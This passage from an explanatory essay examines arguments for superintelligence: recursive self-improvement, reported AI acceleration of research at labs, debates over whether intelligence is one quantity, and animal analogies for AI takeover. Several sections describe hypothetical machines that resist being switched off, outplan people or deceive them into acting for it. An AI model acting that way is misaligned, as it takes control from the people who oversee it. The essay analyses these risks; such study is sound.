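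OpenAI followed it in October with a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast computer programs can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

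These proofs show that machines can go beyond what human mathematicians have achieved. Like a perfect score on a puzzle test, they don't show how far beyond, since a slight edge could have been enough. People may also have been closer to some of the answers than it seems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

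Like Go, mathematics gives a machine reliable feedback. A program can check every step of a formal proof, so AI agents can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI agents translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, but computers can test that work too. Success in running a country or winning over a hostile audience is much harder to check, so the proofs are weak evidence of how far ability in such tasks could rise above the human level.

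The Unique Games Conjecture, if true, also puts a limit on superintelligence. Suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage for every network, unless a vast class of problems that experts believe to be hard is actually easy. A superintelligence would be bound by this too, though it might do better on the networks that come up in practice.

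### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a rapid rise past the human level in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

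Good's argument makes it likely that the machine would be better than people at designing its successor. It doesn't settle how much better the successor would be or how long it would take to design, because the second improvement may be harder to find than the first. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one at least as easy to find. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) explains it as the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation.

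The table shows two series, one with this condition and one without. In both, a machine with an ability of 100 takes a year to build a successor with an ability of 150. In the first, every generation is 50% better than the last and works 50% faster. In the second, each gain is half the previous one, and every generation takes a year.

| Generation | Accelerating: ability | Month reached | Fading: ability | Month reached |
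|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 12 | 150 | 12 |
| 2 | 225 | 20 | 175 | 24 |
| 3 | 338 | 25 | 188 | 36 |
| 4 | 506 | 29 | 194 | 48 |
| 5 | 759 | 31 | 197 | 60 |

The waits in the accelerating series are 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on. They add up to less than 36 months however many generations there are, so mathematically ability becomes infinite within three years. No physical machine could reach infinite ability. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) distinguishes this kind of growth from growth that is extremely fast but still finite on any given date. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense requires only growth of the finite kind.

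The series with shrinking gains never reaches 200. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, uses this example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to show that a machine could keep improving itself forever without improving very much in total.

The pace of improvement depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If each 50% gain takes 50% more work than the one before, the machine's greater ability exactly offsets the extra work. Each generation then takes a year, and ability grows almost 58-fold in a decade. If the work doubles each time instead, successive generations take 12 months, then 16, then 21.

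The argument for an intelligence explosion has it begin at about the human level because people now do the research. Once a machine can do a researcher's job, a company can add as many researchers as it has computers to run them on. The machine could reach that point while still being worse than a child at other tasks, such as tidying a room. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists among the standard objections the question of why the explosion should begin near the human level. This would be a good objection if the argument treated humans as a special point on a scale of intelligence, but it doesn't.

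### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the condition probably doesn't hold for long. Growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so he wants strong evidence for it, and he thinks its defenders have offered little.

His best-known objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, because a process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step. He points to physical limits on energy and on the size of transistors. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as it did in chess.

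The figures on chips also suggest a reply. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which makes more than 20 doublings over the period. If research effort rose 18-fold, it rose by only about 14% with each doubling. Better chips didn't create more human researchers, but they would create more AI ones, because a company could run twice as many on the same budget each time the price of computing halved. If the workforce doubles each time the work gets 14% harder, progress speeds up. This also partly answers the point about performance, since a company can use the extra computing power to run more copies even when it can't make each copy much cleverer.

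The reply doesn't account for bottlenecks. AI research needs experiments, which run on the same chips as the AIs doing the research, and a million AIs waiting for one experiment are no faster than ten. The reply also depends on AI getting harder to improve at about the rate chips did. Economists had more than forty years of data on chips, but the record for modern AI is much shorter.

Some critics think the data already refute the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) observes that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%. People also did most of the research in those years, whereas Good's argument is about what happens when machines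 do it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four broader measures and finds strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, seem to be the cause. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new method can produce a jump like this even if AI didn't help find it, so the acceleration isn't yet evidence of the feedback that Good described.

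### What the AI companies report

By late 2026 the companies were measuring that feedback directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

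Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but agents would probably do worse on research as a whole, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep those they expect an agent to get wrong. OpenAI had reported in September that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that agents did very little of the high-level planning.

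By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October 2026 safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the phrase covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though it usually suggests a machine redesigning itself. AI could help greatly with that work without having sped up the whole process enough to show in October's figures.

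The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks there looking at test results, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and, tentatively, that 80% of the current acceleration came from AI's help. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

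Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on whether the acceleration does compound, which a single speed-up can't show, because the two series in the table above are identical for the first year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, makes the same point about gains over a few generations, and adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

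Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like this start from the wrong data. Forecasters often use test scores to estimate the longest task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. Naam found that such estimates were 33 times as long as the task lengths OpenAI observed in its own research, and 41 times as long as those Google observed. Tests are tidier than real work, so a system's test scores can improve faster than its usefulness to researchers.

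The overall speed-up could stay small for a long time because the work still done by people limits the pace of research. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, research would go 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.9 times as fast. If agents did 90% of it, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes when agents take over the last few percent of the work, so we can infer little from a modest speed-up now about what would happen if people were no longer needed.

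Narayanan doubts this will happen. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, and people to keep the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need human engineers. If AI research is similar, the last few per cent of the work, which people still do, will keep progress close to a human pace. He also thinks this human bottleneck is essential to staying in control, and that governments should regulate the fully automated loop that would remove it.

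## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Bostrom and Yudkowsky correct the everyday picture of intelligence by moving minds to different points on a line. Other critics of that picture think minds cannot be placed on a single line at all. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask how close Einstein is to the village idiot, or how far past Einstein a machine could go.

### Many kinds of thinking

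In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) describes intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each of which varies separately. He says that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and that a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

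Kelly also doubts that any one machine will do everything better than people. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group are stronger, faster and more precise than we are, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He attributes this to trade-offs, since a design that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one.

The trade-off between generality and performance is real, but it limits general machines relative to specialised ones, not relative to people. A phone takes worse photographs than a professional camera of the same year, but far better ones than a digital camera from the 1990s, because its parts are better. A general-purpose AI could likewise be worse than a specialised program at every task and still be better than people at all of them. It could also use the specialised programs, as people use calculators.

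Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. This fits badly with the rest of his case. If intelligence isn't a single scale, humans can't be at the top of it, and his examples of squirrels and calculators show that humans don't have the maximum of every separate ability either.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve many goals in many environments. To turn this into a single score, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single list or set of weights is correct. One choice of list and weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, would give a very different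 number. People look intelligent on lists that people draw up, but we would look stupid on a list that included detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi without paper.

They expect AI to remain what they call strange intelligence, with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few humans would make. They think this is much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. That forecast may be right, but it doesn't follow from their point about weights, because a machine could beat people at every task even if there were no natural way to combine the results into an overall score.

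### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who later started the ARC-AGI tests, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence doesn't exist. He wrote that an octopus is good at the problem of being an octopus, and a human at the problem of being human. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, which adds that a brain is one piece of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In his view, our surroundings, rather than our brains, currently limit our intelligence.

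Chollet also cited a theorem known as "no free lunch". Averaged over all possible problems, no method of solving them does better than chance. Yudkowsky replied, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that this average gives as much weight to worlds without any patterns as to worlds like ours. He compared several ways of predicting a series of coin tosses:

- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for only one kind of coin.
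- Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151 ÷ 227, or 67%. The rule gradually learns the bias of any coin.
- A person can also notice a pattern. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time, while the person soon predicts each toss correctly.

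Each method works in more kinds of world than the one before it, although none works in all of them. Yudkowsky says that humans solve a more general problem than octopuses do in the same sense, and that this is why people have walked on the Moon.

This deals with the theorem, but Chollet's point that intelligence depends on surroundings is harder to dismiss. The astronauts who reached the Moon depended on the work of hundreds of thousands of people and on centuries of physics, and a person raised alone in a forest would not have got there. Still, chimpanzees raised in human homes, in much the same surroundings as a child, have not learned engineering. Both the brain and its surroundings matter, and an AI trained on most of what people have written starts with a good deal of human culture.

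Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls for a definition of intelligence that would let researchers compare two systems with each other and with humans. He later called intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper limit, and compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Towell quotes this remark in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and mostly rejects it. Because a ratio is a single number, the disagreement with Yudkowsky on Chollet's later view is largely about how far intelligence can rise above the human level, rather than about whether minds can be compared at all.

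### What an IQ score measures

Brock argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts, an objection he thinks he can make without defining intelligence. He quotes Altman's claim that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts.

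Scales differ in how much their numbers mean:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Brock's example is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.
- An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68.
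- A ratio scale has a true zero as well. A plank of two metres really is twice as long as a plank of one metre.

An IQ score only compares a person with other people. Test makers set the scores to form a bell curve around an average of 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98% of people, and about one person in 740 scores 145 or higher. On the same curve, only one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, and 76 billion is about nine times the number of people alive.

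The IQ scale gives no meaning to a score of 10,000 for a machine or 10 for a mouse. It has no zero, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 70. Its equal steps come from the bell curve that the test makers chose, and nothing shows that going from 100 to 115 takes as much extra ability as going from 130 to 145.

Yudkowsky's diagram has the same weakness. It has to put some distance between a mouse, a chimpanzee and two humans along a line, but at best we know their order. Similarly, an evenly spaced drawing of the Mohs scale would rank minerals correctly by hardness but badly misrepresent how much harder diamond is than the others.

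Brock shows that the assumption that intelligence is a quantity lacks support, but doesn't show that it is false. People could tell which of two baths was hotter long before anyone had a thermometer, and temperature turned out to be a quantity. Intelligence might also turn out to be one, or it might be more like health, which nobody expects to measure in units.

### The general factor

The main evidence that intelligence is something like a single quantity is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this among schoolchildren in 1904. The general factor, often called *g*, is the single number that best summarises a person's results across many such tests.

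In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander says he thinks "intelligent" is a useful word in the way that "strong" is. He cites a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is about the same, at 0.76. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother by any test, but whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may depend on the test. Similarly, neither Einstein nor Beethoven is clearly the more intelligent.

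Mathematical and verbal skills have a correlation of 0.72, so if someone is two standard deviations above average in mathematics, the best guess is that they are 1.44 above average in verbal skills. Many people will be far from that guess. Alexander mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is about the 99th percentile. Some professors at the local university would probably score higher.

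The factor also predicts knowledge that people don't learn for school. In *Bright People Know More About Wine*, Krolo and Bates (2026) gave 525 people a short intelligence test and a quiz based on an established wine exam. People who were one standard deviation higher in general ability scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher on the quiz, and the link remained after they controlled for jobs in the wine trade.

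Psychologists disagree about what the factor is. McGrew (2026), in *Beyond IQ*, suggests that it may be an emergent property rather than a biological entity in the brain. Abilities could correlate because they help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading adds to the vocabulary. Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, objects that IQ tests miss most of what people mean by intelligence, which includes being sensible, witty and observant.

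The general factor describes differences among people, so the abilities it links may not go together in a machine. People who are quick at mental arithmetic tend to have good vocabularies, but a calculator can do arithmetic without having any vocabulary. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this doesn't mean they have the other abilities that a person with the same score would probably have.

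The evidence from other species is more disputed. In 2011 Simon Reader and two colleagues compared 62 primate species, using published reports of behaviour such as tool use, deception and learning from others. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after allowing for how much scientists had studied each species. But reports of behaviour are a crude measure of ability. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children directly. They did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone. A single overall score for each species would hide this difference.

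### Scores for machines

Researchers can put AI systems on one scale with an item response model, a method that exam designers developed for people. It gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty. In a simple version, the chance that a system solves a task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)),

where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With one more unit of ability it is 73%, and with two more it is 88%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the actual results. The systems need not all have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

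Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It fixed the scale by giving an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the zero in Celsius, but equal steps are meaningful because in the simple version of the model each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of solving any task by 2.718. If the model fits the results well, the scores form an interval scale, though Brock thinks no one has justified claiming one.

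The scale covers only the tasks used to build it, though, and it works only if roughly the same tasks are hard for different systems. This is mostly true of language models, partly because companies build them in similar ways from similar data. If one system solved all the physics problems and none of the geography problems, and another did the reverse, a single ability score for each could not describe both well. Adding humans or octopuses to the scale would raise the same problem.

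Legg and Hutter tried to avoid depending on any particular set of tests by including every possible one. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. The parts of the formula mean the following:

- An environment, μ, is any game, task or world that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards. The rewards in each environment can add up to at most 1.
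- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^−K(μ) is the weight that the environment receives. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count the most.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

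Suppose a simple game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 25. The simple game then has a weight of 1/32, and chess about 1/34,000,000. A basic learning program that earns half the reward in the simple game and none in chess scores 0.016 across the two. A perfect chess program that can do nothing else scores 0.00000003, about 500,000 times less. This is why Legg and Hutter rank IBM's Deep Blue below a basic learning program.

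Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) describes a prototype test that estimates it, and applies the test to several artificial agents. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score, because human brains are specialised for handling information from human senses. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on those at or below that level.

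The most damaging problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, someone can choose a language that puts the agent's score as close as they like to the maximum. In that language, a very short program describes a world that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does and punishes any other behaviour. Such languages are contrived, but researchers have not found a principled way to decide which language is the natural one. The universal measure therefore still depends on a choice of weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

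### Ranking minds without a scale

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on their book's website. They agree that intelligence, including animal intelligence, isn't a single quantity. But they say that humans still far outdo chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

The idea of dominance makes their reply precise. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability compared, and better at one or more. The table gives made-up scores out of ten for three minds.

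| Ability | Adult | Toddler | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Writing | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Handling objects | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The adult dominates the toddler, and so ranks higher however the four abilities are weighted. Neither the adult nor the AI system dominates the other, because the AI system is better at mathematics and writing, while the adult is better at handling objects. If all four abilities count equally, the adult averages 6.25 and the AI system 6. If mathematics counts double, the adult averages 6 and the AI system 6.6. So the order of these two depends on the weights, as the critics say.

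Dominance requires only ordinal scales. If the AI system's mathematics score changed from 9 to 900, the adult would still dominate the toddler, and every other comparison would stay the same. Ranking minds this way doesn't require a zero, equal steps or a definition of intelligence, so Brock's objection doesn't apply to it.

Dominance can only be judged against a list of abilities. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other, because any two agents that behave differently will each do better than the other in some environment. Even an ordinary list can rule out a ranking that seems obvious. In the table, the AI system doesn't dominate the toddler, who is better at handling objects. Humans probably don't dominate chimpanzees either, since chimpanzees are likely better at choosing a route through the treetops.

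*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the book's website, offers a looser test for such cases. If one sibling is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are level. Such a lopsided result would also be evidence that the skills have something in common. If each skill were a separate coin toss, the chance of the same sibling winning all of just twenty would be about 1 in 500,000. The test's weakness is that the count depends on how the skills are divided. Anyone can change it by splitting novel-writing into a hundred skills or treating all of mathematics as one.

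It is safer to name the skills that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument requires only that AI surpass humans at skills of great practical importance. If the table leaves out handling objects, the AI system dominates the adult. The main question is then whether it is fair to leave that skill out. A machine that can't handle objects needs robots or people to act for it, and people can refuse unless it can pay, persuade or deceive them.

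Brock (2026) argues in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that anyone who claims machines could overpower us must identify what the machines could do and explain how that would give them power over people who may oppose them. Calling the machines "smarter" doesn't explain this, but an account of how their abilities in research, persuasion and hacking would combine might.

The objection to a single scale defeats any claim that depends on exact distances. Nobody can show that Einstein is only slightly smarter than the village idiot, that a machine will be as far above us as we are above ants, or that a machine at "PhD level" has nearly reached the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a quantity. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion still works if we state it in other units, such as the months AI systems take to design a better AI system.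 The objection also doesn't rule out a machine that beats every human at everything that matters for power, because we can compare machines and humans on one ability at a time.

### Uneven abilities and how people judge them

Current AI systems have uneven abilities, performing far above the human level on some tasks and poorly on others. OpenAI's research agents, for example, were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models.

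The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives a more everyday example. Its author asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. Yet the same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. The author argued that no human could grow up with such a mixture of abilities, so people should stop drawing charts that put humans and AI on one line.

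Several readers disagreed. One reported that o3, a newer model from OpenAI, got the word count right. Another pointed out that language models handle text in chunks that don't match words, so the task is harder for them than it looks, and that a person speaking without preparation couldn't stop at exactly 269 words either. A third expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. In that case, a single line would describe the overall trend reasonably well, even if it didn't describe any particular model.

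People can judge one another by one or two abilities because human abilities go together. A man who can't count to 269 probably can't write software, and a woman who explains tax law clearly can probably add up a bill. The same inference is unreliable for machines. People may see a chatbot miscount words and conclude that it is nowhere near human intelligence, or see it write an elegant essay and trust it with a task that it will get wrong.

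In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested how people make such inferences. They showed people a question that a person or a language model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether this changed how well they expected the same person or model to do on another question. They collected about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because their good answers led people to trust them too much.

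Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against the opposite error of concluding too much from a single failure, which shows only that a system has a blind spot. Critics have treated absurd mistakes by image-recognition programs, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, as proof that the programs understand nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

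Such failures could explain why people doubt superintelligence, for reasons that have little to do with where they place Einstein. A person who has watched an AI fail at something easy may put it far below humans and see no reason to worry about intelligence greater than ours. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until an AI acts just like us might be caught off guard.

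## Animal comparisons used to explain the risk

Writers who want people to take superintelligence seriously often ask them to imagine being an animal. This uses the animal-to-human scale, which supposedly makes people complacent, to alarm them instead. People already rank humans above gorillas, ants and chickens, and know how those animals fare. When a machine takes the humans' place and humans take the animals' place, people can easily see the danger without knowing anything about computers.

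### Gorillas, ants, chickens and chimpanzees

The gorilla comparison is about losing control. In his 2014 book, Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws but "we have cleverer brains", and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that our fate would likewise depend on a superintelligent machine. He used the comparison again in a 2015 radio interview, KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side*, a week after he and other experts signed a letter urging research to make AI's effect on humanity positive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines.

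The gorilla sentence in Bostrom's book is about dependence, which can turn out well or badly, but listeners may hear it as a prediction of extinction. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his gorillas as a species "at the edge of annihilation". Gorillas have not controlled whether people harm or help them. People have cut down their forests and hunted them for meat, but rangers and vets have also helped the number of mountain gorillas rise from about 680 in 2008 to more than 1,000 a decade later.

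Speakers bring up ants when someone asks why a machine would want to hurt people. In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris said that we don't hate ants and sometimes step over them, but that we kill them "without a qualm" when we want to put up a building. He worried that machines could treat us with similar disregard. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* reports that Yudkowsky made a similar point to the journalist Ezra Klein, saying that people who build a skyscraper on top of an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants.

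Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, uses chickens as his example. In The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like below the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". A year later he was still describing AI systems as new beings that would soon be much smarter than us, according to Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we're not just creating new beings* (2026). Chickens show that a species can be numerous and useful to a more intelligent one without being well off. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, and most of them live in crowded sheds for a few weeks before slaughter.

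The chimpanzee comparison is for people who think they could always switch a superintelligent machine off. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees hadn't switched off humanity, since "they certainly had reasons". He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better.

Humans can't easily give an example of a plan that no human could foresee, because they would have to think of it themselves. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gets around this by imagining that ants have somehow made humans serve them. The humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to ant colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain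 anteater farms to them afterwards.

### The second species argument

The reasoning behind these comparisons is known as the "second species" argument, a name that comes from Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of other animals.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. Machines may come to exceed humans in the same way.
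4. So machines may come to control the fate of humans.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's shortest version of the argument is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He often uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, though he admits that it is "very far from airtight logic". AI Impacts states a much stronger conclusion, that humans will lose control and the future will lose most of its value.

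Humans clearly control the fate of gorillas. They have less control over rats and mosquitoes, despite trying to get rid of them for centuries. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), adds the emus of Australia. In 1932 soldiers with machine guns went after emus that were damaging farmers' crops, and the birds scattered and mostly escaped. Cegłowski says the emus won, but bounty hunters killed about 57,000 of them in six months of 1934, and about a century earlier settlers had wiped out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island. Humans don't always get their way with other animals at first, but they usually do when they want it badly enough.

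Cegłowski's better-known example is a cat. He said that Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive but could not talk his cat into its carrier if it didn't want to go. He argued that an AI on a server would also have no body and would have to rely on talking. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the argument in June 2026. The example shows that a brilliant mind with no hands and no helpers has little power. But Hawking had helpers and could have asked one to pick up the cat. An AI that can pay, persuade or deceive people also has many more ways to influence them than Hawking had to influence his cat.

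### Intelligence or culture

Among other animals, intelligence doesn't seem to bring much power. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any clear sense. Human power may come less from clever individuals than from culture, the knowledge people pass on and add to.

The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, thinks no individual could design even a kayak from scratch. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that larger and better-connected populations build up know-how faster. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), he cites studies of Polynesia and Oceania, where more populous islands had more sophisticated fishing tools. He also points to Britain, where innovation jumped after 1840, when anyone could post a letter for a penny.

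The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that language alone could have given humans a very large advantage, even if they were otherwise no more intelligent than other primates. History also gives the culture objection some support, because human power over gorillas grew enormously while human brains changed little. For nearly all of our species' existence, the survival of gorillas did not depend on human choices.

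The best reply is that machines can have culture too. They already start with much of ours, and Ngo thinks the path to superintelligence may involve many copies of an AI that cooperate and learn from one another. Hinton said he became worried when he realised that digital minds have a large advantage over biological ones. He began his explanation by describing how people share what they learn slowly, in sentences. If Henrich is right that numbers and connections are important, a million copies that share everything they learn would be a more serious rival than one brilliant machine.

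Culture makes gorillas a misleading comparison for humans. Gorillas have almost no technology, while humans have a great deal and would still have it when machines overtook them in intelligence. People facing a superintelligence might be more like a human society facing another with better weapons than like gorillas facing humans. Such encounters have often been disastrous for the weaker society, as they were for the Aztecs. But disease and alliances mattered as well as technology, and some weaker societies kept their independence.

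### Which abilities give power

Humans control the fate of gorillas, and machines could control ours in the same way only if they surpassed us in whatever gives humans their power. A calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, as AI Impacts notes, but this does not give it power over people.

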